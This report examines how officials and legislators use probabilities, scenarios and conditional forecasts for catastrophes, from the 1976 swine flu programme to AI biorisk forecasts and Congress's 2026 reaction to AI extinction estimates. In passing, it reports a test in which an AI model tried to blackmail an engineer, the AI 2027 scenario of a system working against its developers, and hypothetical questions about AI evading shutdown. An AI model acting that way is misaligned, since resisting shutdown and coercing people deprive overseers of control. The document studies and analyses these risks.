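| Health secretary's note, 15 March | "Will" happen | One million American deaths |
| President Ford's announcement, 24 March | "Very real possibility" | Nobody knows exactly |
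| Assistant health secretary's testimony to Congress | "Strong possibility" | Virus related to that of 1918, which killed about half a million Americans |

#### From a possibility to a plan

In his memo, David Sencer, the CDC's director, listed under "Assumptions" a strong possibility of widespread swine flu the following winter. He then recommended a programme to immunise 213 million people in three months, at a cost of $134 million.

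In the memo, Sencer also presented two decisions with different deadlines as a single choice, "go or no go". Manufacturers grew the vaccine in eggs and had to order them within about two weeks, but the government could have waited months before deciding whether to vaccinate anyone.

On 15 March, Sencer and other officials briefed David Mathews, the secretary of health, education and welfare. Mathews asked what the probability was, and an official replied, "Unknown." Mathews later told Neustadt and Fineberg that he took this to mean more than zero, and that this was enough to justify acting. He said no politician could "face the electorate later" and say that a risk of 2% or 5% had seemed too small to spend money on.

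Mathews was appointed, but he was judging the incentives of people who have to win elections. He was not quite showing probability neglect himself, since he mentioned the odds and explained why they wouldn't protect a politician from blame.

Later that morning, Mathews wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976", which turned Sencer's planning assumption into a prediction within two days. He had apparently doubled the 1918 death toll because the population had doubled since then.

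Neustadt and Fineberg point out that some experts may have applied their private figure twice, to the chance that the virus would spread and to the chance that it would be as severe as in 1918. The chance of another 1918 pandemic would then be between 1 in 2,500 (0.02 × 0.02) and 1 in 25 (0.2 × 0.2). If such a pandemic would have killed a million Americans, the expected number of deaths was between 400 and 40,000.

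Ford asked Congress for $135 million. Even with a perfect vaccine, the programme would have cost about $340,000 per expected death prevented at the lower odds and about $3,400 at the higher odds, not counting deaths prevented in a milder pandemic. The experts' doubts therefore did not make the programme foolish. But members of Congress couldn't make this comparison, because nobody had told them the odds.

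#### The votes in Congress

Ford, too, had asked for the probability before deciding. Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, refused to give one, although he once offered "one to 99". Ford then met a group of leading scientists and asked whether any objected. None did, but one later regretted keeping quiet.

Cooper was also the main witness before Congress. Neustadt and Fineberg write that legislators treated his statements as science and gave him what he asked for. The House approved the money on 5 April by 354 votes to 12, and the Senate followed on 9 April by 61 to 7. The House vote better reflects what legislators thought of the programme, because a Senate committee added $1.8 billion for jobs to the bill before the Senate voted. Neither vote shows what probability members took "strong possibility" to mean.

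By July nobody had found another outbreak, and most specialists thought a pandemic was becoming less likely each week. Ford asked Cooper whether anything had changed. Cooper replied that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. This was accurate, but it gave Ford no reason to reconsider. If Cooper had given a probability in March, such as 10%, he could have told Ford in July that it had fallen to 3%.

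Congress had to vote again that summer because insurers refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers. A bill to make the federal government responsible for any claims made no progress until early August, when a mysterious disease killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Pennsylvania. For a few days swine flu seemed a possible cause, and a House subcommittee approved the bill. On 5 August the CDC ruled out swine flu, and the full committee stopped work on the bill.

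Ford publicly complained about the delay, and both chambers passed the bill on 10 August, before House members even had copies of it. The televised funerals did more to get the bill passed than any new estimate of the risk, although pressure from Ford and the approaching recess also mattered.

#### How it ended

Vaccination began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people, but the pandemic never came. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December after reports that some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis and occasionally death. Advisers later estimated one extra case for every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinations, which implies 200 to 400 extra cases among 40 million people.

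That outcome doesn't prove the decision was wrong, since an event with a 10% probability usually doesn't happen. Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticize officials for committing to more than they had to in March and never saying what would change their minds. Like the former Treasury adviser, they value probabilities mainly for the explanations people give when their figures differ. If the experts refuse to give probabilities, Neustadt and Fineberg suggest asking Alexander's question about which evidence would change the plan.

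The private odds of 2–20% come largely from interviews held after the pandemic had failed to appear, so some experts may have remembered being more doubtful than they had been. But several had given figures anonymously to an academic study within weeks of the meeting. They could put numbers on the risk but disliked doing so in front of laypeople.

### Britain's reasonable worst case

The British government routinely tells its departments to prepare for a "reasonable worst case", a severe but plausible version of a disaster. This helps a hospital manager, who needs to know how many beds to plan for and can do little with a 3% chance of a pandemic. "Reasonable" means that officials leave out the most extreme possibilities, so an actual disaster could be worse.

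The label "reasonable worst case" can be very misleading. The UK government's 2017 public risk register gave a reasonable worst case of up to 750,000 deaths for pandemic flu and up to 100 for a new infectious disease other than flu. Covid-19, which belonged to the second group, killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service organisations in England, reports that the official inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic found that the government had relied too heavily on one scenario, a flu pandemic, and had planned to cope with the effects of a disease instead of preventing its spread. A scenario that starts with millions of people already ill helps ministers make decisions about hospitals and mortuaries, but not about how to stop the disease earlier.

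#### What ministers knew in February 2020

In the first half of February 2020, officials were circulating a new reasonable worst case for Covid-19. As many as 80% of the population might catch it, and half of those infected might show symptoms. According to the article *COVID*, whose author had access to the planning documents at the time, people hoped most cases would be fairly mild. If 80% of the UK's 67 million people had caught the virus and 1% of those had died, about 540,000 people would have died.

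The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* found that the governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland all knew about this scenario and the very large loss of life it implied, but failed to appreciate the level of risk or act with urgency. The inquiry called February 2020 "a lost month".

Mark Sedwill, who was then cabinet secretary, the UK's most senior civil servant, later gave the inquiry one explanation. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that he said the government was slow to act because it concentrated too much on how likely the reasonable worst case was. If he is right, the ministers' response was almost the reverse of probability neglect. It also differed from that of Mathews, who heard "unknown" and treated the risk as large enough to act on.

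A probability might have helped in both countries, but it wouldn't have guaranteed a better decision. If British ministers had heard that the worst case had a 10% chance, they could have calculated an expected loss of 54,000 lives, or they could have been reassured by the 90% chance of avoiding it and waited. The probability of the worst case also depended on what ministers did.

Nearly all these ministers were also legislators, but they received confidential advice that backbenchers never see. The inquiry also judged them knowing how the pandemic had turned out.

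The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the governments stop relying on a single reasonable worst case and assess a wider variety of scenarios. This should make it harder to mistake one scenario for a forecast or an upper limit. But unless officials also explain how likely each scenario is, ministers who prefer not to act may pick the mildest, as people pick the convenient end of a range.

### Experiments with scenarios and forecasts

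Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) compared scenarios with forecasts in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*. Participants had to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, with several goals and a very uncertain future. They all explored a large set of options with a computer tool, which presented the future as scenarios to some participants and as forecasts to others.

Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but people who saw scenarios were significantly more likely to choose robust strategies, which performed well across the whole range of possible futures. The researchers attribute this largely to that group's greater attention to the worst cases.

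A robust strategy isn't always the one with the best average result. Here is an invented example, in which the figures are tonnes of fish caught:

| | Good future (70%) | Middling future (20%) | Stocks collapse (10%) | Average, weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 100 | 60 | 0 | 82 |
| Strategy B | 80 | 70 | 50 | 75 |

Someone looking at the probabilities might choose A for its higher average, while someone thinking about a collapse might choose B. Choosing B makes sense if losing the whole catch would ruin the town, because seven extra tonnes in an average year wouldn't make up for that. But if fishermen could easily find other work, the scenarios would have led people to give up too much catch for safety.

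RAND's summary of the study doesn't identify the participants as policymakers, and people making a recommendation about fish don't face the risks that legislators take when they vote. The experiment is modest evidence that legislators who read scenarios will think more about worst cases, but it doesn't show that they would pass better laws.

Picturing an event can also make it seem more likely. In a study published in 1978, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory was more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. A vivid scenario may affect a legislator in the same way, though Carroll's participants weren't judging catastrophes.

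Analysts can also build scenarios around a policy's weaknesses. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) uses experiments and interviews with decision-makers to evaluate one method of doing this, called scenario discovery. Analysts simulate many futures and look for the conditions under which a proposed policy would miss its goals. Each set of conditions becomes a scenario.

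A legislature could ask the same question without a computer. For example, a bill that requires companies to test AI systems before public release would fail if a company used a dangerous system internally and never released it. The sponsor can fix that gap without knowing exactly how likely a company is to do this.

*Looking back on looking forward*, a review by the European Environment Agency, warns that even well-made scenarios may have no effect on policy if they contain irrelevant information, lack the support of the people involved or don't fit into the work of the organisation receiving them.

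### A refugee forecast that ministries used

Forecasters in the Czech Republic had more success after turning a forecast into scenarios. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, widely circulated estimates were that tens of thousands of refugees would arrive by the end of the year. Czech Priorities, an organisation that promotes forecasting in government, turned its own forecasters' predictions into two scenarios, with 300,000 and 500,000 arrivals.

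The organisation and a partner, PAQ Research, used the scenarios in a study of how to integrate the refugees, more than 430,000 of whom arrived. Several ministries then drew on the study to design housing, education and employment programmes.

Both scenarios gave numbers that officials could plan around, which probably helped. A housing ministry, for example, can work out how many flats 300,000 people need. Czech Priorities also found that most of its partners in government already believed in studying the future but didn't understand probabilistic forecasting, so the figures may have been easier to accept in a familiar format.

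The ministries still lost something when the probabilities disappeared, because they couldn't work out how many shelter places to prepare from the two scenarios alone. Suppose a missing place, which leaves a family sleeping in a station, is four times as bad as an unused one. The plan that does the least harm on average is to prepare enough places that the chance of needing more is 20%. The ministries should then have prepared for 500,000 arrivals if the chance of exceeding that number was 20%, but for fewer if the chance was only 2%.

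This account comes from the organisation that produced the forecast, which has an interest in showing its work was useful. The officials were also mostly civil servants dealing with an event that had already begun. A legislator has less reason to accept a scenario about a disaster that may be decades away, and can't check it at the border a few weeks later.

### The Atlantic circulation and Iceland

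The Atlantic overturning circulation is a system of currents that carries warm water north and makes northern Europe milder. If it collapsed, winters in Iceland could become far colder, and sea ice might surround the country.

Scientists disagree about how likely the Atlantic overturning circulation is to collapse. In 2021 the IPCC had medium confidence that no abrupt collapse would occur before 2100. In October 2024, 44 scientists warned the Nordic governments in an open letter that officials had greatly underestimated the risk. In a 2025 study by Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues that looked beyond 2100, the circulation eventually shut down in 70% of model runs with high emissions, 37% with intermediate emissions and 25% with low emissions. These are shares of a limited set of simulations, so a minister can't simply read them as the probability of a collapse.

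Iceland's government acted while scientists still disagreed about the possible collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had taken the possible collapse to its National Security Council, the first time it had treated a specific climate phenomenon as a potential threat to the country's existence. Ministries began to consider how a collapse would affect energy and food supplies, transport and infrastructure. Jóhann Páll Jóhannsson, the climate minister and an elected member of parliament, called it a direct threat to national security.

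Like American officials in 1976, Iceland's ministers acted on a severe scenario without an agreed probability. But they committed mainly to study and preparation, which cost little and are worth doing across a wide range of probabilities. Iceland would need a better idea of the odds before spending money to rebuild its ports or power system for a much colder climate.

### AI 2027

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 70%, published a scenario called *AI 2027* with four co-authors. It describes, often month by month, how a fictional American company uses AI to speed up its own AI research while competing with China. By late 2027 the company has evidence that its best system is working against it, and a small group of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it. *AI 2027* has two endings, one in which the group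 carries on and AI eventually kills nearly everyone, and another in which the group slows down and humanity survives.

A reader learns much more from AI 2027 than from Kokotajlo's 70% estimate, because the scenario includes a cause (automated research), a date and a decision that somebody could make differently. A legislator might conclude from it that governments need to know what companies' unreleased systems can do. But she can't tell from the two endings how likely either is, and might assume they are equally likely because there are two.

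In May 2025, weeks after the scenario was published, US Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in an interview that he had read Kokotajlo's paper. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. Whether to pause is the central decision in the scenario, and Vance could see why it was difficult without a probability. He had been a senator until that January and could still break ties in the Senate, but the interview doesn't show that the scenario changed any policy.

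There is less evidence that members of Congress have used *AI 2027*, though some have used similar stories. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a June 2025 House hearing on competition with China over AI. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, played a film clip to illustrate "a rogue AI army" that had escaped human control, and said he was working on a bill to require advanced AI to be aligned with human values. Representative Neal Dunn, a Republican, asked about a test in which one of Anthropic's models had tried to blackmail an engineer. He replied "I'm not sure I feel a lot better" when the company's witness tried to reassure him.

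Representative Nathaniel Moran, also a Republican, raised the prospect of AI systems doing their own research, which is the main cause of the disaster in *AI 2027*. That doesn't show he had read it, since researchers had discussed the idea for decades. Neither the film clip nor the blackmail test gives a legislator the probability of a catastrophe. The clip can only help people imagine a loss of control, while the test shows that a real model behaved badly under artificial conditions.

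The title of *AI 2027* may also mislead anyone who reads it as a forecast. Kokotajlo later explained that when the authors published it, they already thought such powerful AI would probably arrive after 2027. A legislator who doesn't know this may decide that the authors were wrong about the danger if such AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027.

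## Forecasts that depend on what is done

A conditional forecast is the probability of an event given that another event or policy happens first. Statisticians write the probability of catastrophe under a policy as P(catastrophe | policy), where the vertical bar means "given". *AI 2027* gives no odds for either of its endings, but a forecaster could estimate the chance of disaster if the group in the story slows down, and the chance if it carries on.

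### What a law changes

A legislator deciding on a bill needs two of these numbers, P(catastrophe | law) and P(catastrophe | no law). The difference between them is the risk that the law would remove. An expert's overall probability mixes the two, depending on how likely she thinks the law is to pass:

P(catastrophe) = P(law) × P(catastrophe | law) + P(no law) × P(catastrophe | no law)

Suppose two witnesses give a bill an even chance of passing. The first puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% without the law and 4% with it. The second puts it at 7% either way. Both would tell a committee that their overall probability is 7%, but the first thinks the law removes 6 percentage points of risk and the second thinks it has no effect. If the catastrophe would cost 100 units and the law costs 5, passing the law is justified on the first witness's figures but not on the second's.

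The overall probability also changes with the bill's chance of passing. If the first witness comes to think the bill has a 90% chance of passing, her overall probability falls from 7% to 4.6%. An opponent could cite the fall as a sign that the law is no longer necessary, although her estimate fell only because she expects the law to pass. Three participants in the 2023 debate on AI risk similarly lowered their estimates because policymakers were paying more attention.

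### Observing a law and enacting one

Even a conditional forecast can mislead a legislator if the expert treats a law's passage as evidence about the danger instead of estimating how passing the law would change it. Legislatures often act after frightening news, so the passage of a strict law may be a sign that the danger is high.

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance that advanced AI turns out to be hazardous and an 80% chance that it turns out to be mild:

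| | AI is hazardous | AI is mild |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe without the law | 30% | 2% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the law | 20% | 1% |

The law reduces the risk whether AI is hazardous or mild. But if the expert learns only that it has passed, she will think AI is probably hazardous and put the risk at about 13.7%. If she learns only that it has failed, she will think AI is probably mild and put the risk at about 3.5%. A legislator who compared these two numbers would conclude that the law nearly quadruples the risk.

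She has to keep the 20% and 80% fixed to find the law's effect. The risk is then 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 1%, or 4.8%, with the law and 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 2%, or 7.6%, without it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a separate notation for this, P(catastrophe | do(law)), to show that someone imposes the condition rather than observing it. A committee can get the same result by asking a witness to imagine that the bill passes for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI is.

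### AI and engineered epidemics

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 top generalist forecasters, for conditional forecasts of a biological disaster. Participants estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They then repeated the estimate for 13 possible advances in large language models and for several safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these median answers from the experts:

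| Condition | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards in place | 0.4% |

One safeguard was for AI companies to keep their most advanced models proprietary and protect them against "jailbreaking", or tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. The other was for major economies to require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

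#### What the safeguards are worth

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the 0.4% forecast with safeguards should be compared with the 1.25% forecast without them, because both assume that AI has enabled half of non-experts to make the virus. The safeguards therefore lower the forecast by 0.85 percentage points. The abstract gives 0.3%, 1.5% and 0.4% in quick succession, so a reader could easily subtract 0.4% from 1.5% and credit the safeguards with a reduction of 1.1 points.

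An epidemic in this study kills at least 100,000 people, so reducing the risk by 0.85 percentage points prevents at least 850 expected deaths a year. A government willing to spend $10 million to prevent one death should therefore be willing to spend $8.5 billion a year on the safeguards if AI has reached the assumed level. Without that advance, the experts estimate the total risk at 0.3%, so safeguards could reduce it by at most 0.3 percentage points.

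The value also depends heavily on how deadly the epidemic would be. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that AI could raise the annual risk from 0.15% to 1.0%, an increase it equates with 12,000 expected deaths a year. That increase is also 0.85 percentage points, but the expected deaths are far higher because the report's figures imply an epidemic that kills more than a million people.

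A legislator can't credit all 0.85 points to a single bill, because the figure is for both safeguards together, with screening required in every major economy. A national law on DNA orders would provide part of one safeguard, and a determined buyer might still order from abroad.

The difference between two median forecasts can also differ from the median of the experts' own estimates of that difference. Suppose three experts think the safeguards would cut the risk from 0.5% to 0.4%, from 1.25% to 1.2%, and from 3% to 0.1%. The median forecast falls from 1.25% to 0.4%, a drop of 0.85 points, but the median of their individual estimates of the drop is only 0.1 points. A committee should ask each expert directly how much the safeguards would reduce the risk.

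#### When the condition comes true

Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030. The institute, working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025. TIME's *In the Loop* (2025) reported that human-caused pandemics could now be "five times more likely" than a year earlier.

That conclusion would follow if the experts still stood by their conditional forecasts, but they had reason to revise them. An expert who thought the test was five years away may have assumed that an AI able to pass it would be better at everything else too. When a model passes early, she may decide that the test was easier than she had thought, or that passing it is weaker evidence of danger.

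Later forecasts suggest that people did not simply switch to the higher number. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists that the institute began after August 2025. The median forecast of the risk for 2028 was again about 0.3%, although the definition now included outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. This evidence is only indirect, because the panel was different and some members may not have known about the o3 result.

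The same survey shows the use of forecasts of the form "if we observe X". A non-profit organisation called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group had only internet access, and the other could also use AI models from the summer of 2025. The median forecaster expected 12% of the first group and 27% of the second to complete all three core tasks. In fact, 6.6% of the first group and 5.2% of the second did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

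After learning this, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged, and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, the participants' median estimate would be 0.7%.

A legislature can fund a trial and decide beforehand what it would do after each possible result, though it can't legislate the result itself. Deciding this in advance would answer Russell Alexander's 1976 question about which evidence would change the plan.

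#### What reached Congress

No legislator appears to have used the study's estimates on the public record, although Congress has considered one of the safeguards. Pannu (2025), in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, asked a House subcommittee for a law requiring companies to screen DNA orders. She gave no probability of an epidemic, and she cited the report on AI and bioterrorism only for the term "uplift", the extra ability that AI gives an attacker.

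*Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), a brief from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, promotes a bill on the subject. The bill would require every seller of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders, with penalties of up to $750,000 for violations. The brief links to the same report but contains no probability. It relies on an estimate that about 100,000 people can already engineer pandemic viruses, and on tests in which companies shipped fragments of dangerous viruses to residential addresses. This evidence may persuade legislators more easily than a forecast because it points to a gap that a law could close, but it doesn't show how much risk would remain afterwards.

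The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a neutral summary for members updated on 16 November, includes no probabilities either. It describes a policy that the White House released on 5 November 2026, which requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers that screen orders. The policy doesn't cover buyers without federal money, so it doesn't meet the condition behind the experts' 0.4% forecast, and an official would be wrong to claim that it had lowered the risk to that level.

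### Choosing what to watch

Before funding a trial or an inquiry, a legislature could ask which result would change experts' minds most. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) develops a method for finding questions whose answers would do this. Experts draw a tree of possible events that ends with the catastrophe. Whether each event happens changes the probability of those after it. According to a page of the same name on the forecasting website Metaculus (2024), the study involved 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters. The final question was whether AI would reduce the human population to below 5,000 before 2100.

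The best questions are those whose answers are likely to move the final probability a long way. A simple version of the calculation multiplies the size of the move after each answer by the chance of getting that answer. Here are three invented questions for an expert who starts at 5%:

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Final risk if "yes" | Final risk if "no" | Average movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
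| Will AI systems evade shutdown in independent tests? | 50% | 7% | 3% | 2 points |
| Will an AI system seize control of a city? | 1% | 50% | 4.5% | 0.9 points |
| Will a new chatbot top the app charts? | 50% | 5% | 5% | 0 |

The seizure of a city would be far more alarming than a failed test, but it is so unlikely that an expert would usually learn little from seeing whether it happens. McCaslin and colleagues found that their experts' questions about events up to 2030 were, on average, about nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. That comparison used probabilities from a small group of superforecasters, so other people might rank the questions differently.

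A tree also lets a legislator see where she and a witness disagree. The forum post *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests borrowing another person's structure and filling in one's own probabilities. A senator might accept that AI systems that evade shutdown are dangerous but doubt that they will appear. She can then ask the witness about that step alone.

The forecasting question that is most informative about a risk does not necessarily identify the best thing to regulate. A smoke alarm indicates whether a house is on fire, but removing its battery doesn't put out the fire. If a law discouraged companies from testing whether their AI systems evade shutdown, reports of failures would stop but the danger would remain.

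### Emission pathways

Legislators have had the longest experience of conditional forecasts with climate change. Scientists can't predict how much coal people will burn in 2070, so they calculate how much the world would warm if emissions followed various paths. In its 2021 report, the IPCC gave best estimates of warming by 2081–2100, compared with the late nineteenth century:

| Carbon dioxide emissions | Warming |
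|---|---|
| Fall to net zero after 2050 | 1.8°C |
| Stay near current levels until mid-century | 2.7°C |
| Roughly double by 2100 | 3.6°C |
| Roughly double by 2050 | 4.4°C |

The IPCC didn't assign a probability to each path, so a legislator can't learn from the table how warm the world is likely to become. The table also doesn't show the effect of a particular law, because each path combines many countries' policies with population growth, technology and the price of fuel. The gap between 2.7°C and 1.8°C is the warming the world would avoid by moving from the higher path to the lower one, and one country's carbon tax could provide only a small part of that reduction.

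#### The dispute over the highest path

The best-known pathway, RCP8.5, dates from 2011 and resembles the last row of the table. It assumes a large population, slow technological progress and no new climate policy. Many later studies and news stories called it "business as usual", which readers could take to mean the most likely future. The scenario's developers had encouraged the label by describing RCP8.5 as a relatively conservative business-as-usual case.

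In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that it was misleading to call RCP8.5, a high-emissions scenario, "business as usual". The scenario required coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century, while actual coal use had levelled off. They thought existing policies were leading to roughly 3°C of warming. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied that RCP8.5 still closely matched total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 and was useful for planning up to mid-century. Both claims can be true, since two emissions paths may stay close for decades before separating.

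The dispute also reached the White House in May 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order on scientific standards that criticised federal agencies for using RCP8.5 and called its assumptions highly unlikely. He was right that nobody should present the path as a likely outcome. But a conditional forecast can be true even if its condition is unlikely. For example, "if the dam breaks, the town will flood" can be true of a very strong dam.

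A legislator who ignores the highest path may also underestimate the risk on lower ones. If emissions stay near current levels until mid-century, the IPCC's range for warming reaches 3.5°C, while its range for the highest path starts at 3.3°C. If the climate is more sensitive to carbon dioxide than scientists expect, it could therefore warm as much on a moderate path as on the highest one.

Slower growth in emissions doesn't prove that earlier warnings were wrong, because some of the slowdown came from policies that governments adopted in response to those warnings. What happens after people act can't disprove a forecast of what would happen without action.

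### Noticing the size of a difference

The right pair of numbers is useful to a legislator only if she cares whether a law removes 0.1 points of risk or 10. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, found that officials respond surprisingly little to differences in how much a programme achieves.

Toma and Bell surveyed 191 employees of 22 US federal agencies, mostly in senior grades, whose work involved evidence about government programmes. Each official read about six imaginary programmes and chose the highest cost at which each would be worth funding, from under $1,000 to $1 billion. They randomly varied how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it changed an outcome that mattered in itself, such as health, or only a step towards one, such as clicks on an advertisement.

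The officials' valuations had an elasticity of 0.33 with respect to impact, which means that a 1% increase in a programme's impact raised their valuation of it by about 0.33%. They valued a programme with ten times the impact only about twice as highly. With an elasticity of 1, they would have valued it ten times as highly.

Two ways of presenting the information helped. One showed a stronger and a weaker version of the same programme side by side. The other was a calculator that showed the annual cost per person helped beside each possible price, using only facts the officials already had.

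| Presentation | Elasticity | Value of a programme with ten times the impact |
|---|---|---|
| One programme at a time | 0.33 | 2.1 times as high |
| With the calculator | 0.53 | 3.4 times as high |
| Side by side | 0.59 | 3.9 times as high |

The improvement with a different page layout suggests that many officials had found it hard to turn the facts into a sum of money. They might have good reasons to value a small programme almost as much as a large one, such as a limited budget or the political benefit of launching anything at all, but those reasons would apply under any layout.

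The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, a blog post about the experiment, explains that the aids worked by lowering officials' valuations of the weaker programmes. Officials stopped making this adjustment once the aids were removed. In a parallel survey of 500 members of the public, elasticity rose from 0.21 to 0.60 when people had both aids.

Only 13% of the invited officials completed the survey, and many were recruited through colleagues responsible for evidence, so other officials may respond even less to impact. The respondents were also appointed, and they were valuing ordinary programmes whose effects were certain. A legislator weighing a small change in the chance of a disaster has a harder calculation to make and also has voters to consider.

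Still, both aids would be easy to adapt for a committee. A briefing could show two bills side by side, one that cuts the annual risk of an epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4% and one that cuts it only to 1.2%. It could then give each bill's cost per expected death prevented. If an epidemic would kill 100,000 people and each bill costs $1 billion a year, the first costs about $1.2 million per expected death prevented and the second $20 million.

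No published experiment appears to have tested how sitting legislators respond to conditional forecasts of a catastrophe. The closest is the one at the Paris climate conference, where some respondents may have ignored the emissions path they were told to assume. A future experiment could borrow the design of *What policymakers want* (2026), a Harvard study. Participants choose which of two programmes to recommend for testing or implementation, and the researchers randomly vary the evidence for each.

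Researchers could run an experiment with legislators that keeps the overall risk at 7% and varies only how much a bill reduces it. Some members would read that the risk is 10% without the bill and 4% with it, and others that it is 7% either way. If both groups supported the bill equally, their support would depend on how frightening the danger sounds, not on whether the bill reduces it.

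## What Congress did with a 10% chance of extinction

In September 2026, members of Congress reacted publicly to an AI researcher's estimate that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years. Most experiments on how politicians treat such estimates tested other people or asked about other topics, so this episode is a rare chance to observe sitting legislators. Their reactions are hard to attribute to the estimate alone, because it coincided with a dramatic resignation, a series of security incidents and an election campaign.

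| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July | Senator Amy Klobuchar promises a bill on AI risks straight after the August recess |
| 10 August | Representative Greg Casar's office publishes a letter asking for hearings on AI models that hacked other organisations |
| 3 September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon announces his resignation, and Evan Hubinger gives the figure of more than 10% |
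| 9 September | Sanders invites senators to a private briefing |
| 10 September | President Trump says he has no concerns about extinction |
| 13 September | House Speaker Mike Johnson calls for a "partnership" with AI companies |
| 16 September | Sanders holds the briefing |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar unveil their bill |

### The posts of 8 September

Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, wrote on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He said the people building AI earnestly believed that it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Solender reported that Coxon had been at the company for four months and gave up his equity to leave.

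Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote in a post quoted in Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, wrote that extinction could happen "in the next few years".

Of the three, only Hubinger gave a probability. His ">10%" is a lower limit, consistent with a belief of 11% or 60%. His period also ran to 2036, while Coxon's ended around 2030. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over the ten years, about 4.3 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030.

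News reports soon blurred these differences. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* attributed double-digit odds to "Anthropic researchers" in general. The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) changed Coxon's "by the end of the decade" to "within a decade", more than doubling the timeframe.

Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Similar estimates, such as Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20%, had been public for years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a vaguer outcome that need not mean extinction.

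### One in ten, from the inside and the outside

Axios explained that researchers can use a p(doom) of 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, but the public heard it as a safety alarm. The article asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still didn't know how to make it safe.

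The number shocked people because hardly anyone would accept a 10% chance of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, and nobody had asked the public whether it accepted that risk from AI.

The plane analogy is less helpful about the evidence, because Boeing's safety chief could point to test flights and past crashes, whereas Hubinger was reporting a judgement. The passenger is also boarding one of today's planes, while the warning is about the next generation, so the sensible response would be to stop Boeing from building the new model rather than to get off the plane. And a passenger who stays at home avoids the crash, but a country that stops developing AI could still be harmed by a system built elsewhere.

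Even if Hubinger was deeply unsure of his 10% estimate, that uncertainty doesn't by itself reduce the expected loss. With about 340 million people in the United States, a 10% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 34 million American lives. A legislator who distrusted his estimate and used 0.1% instead would still face an expected loss of 340,000. Hubinger didn't estimate in his post how much of that risk a law could remove.

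### What members did with the number

By 11 September, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, mostly Democrats and a handful of Republicans. The table sorts the members Solender and Reuters quoted, with additions from Curi (2026), *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, and LaCasse (2026), *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Some members appear more than once.

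| Response | Members |
|---|---|
| Repeated the percentage | None of those quoted |
| Passed on "could kill us all" without the percentage | Sen. Bernie Sanders (independent, Vermont), who pointed colleagues to Coxon's post |
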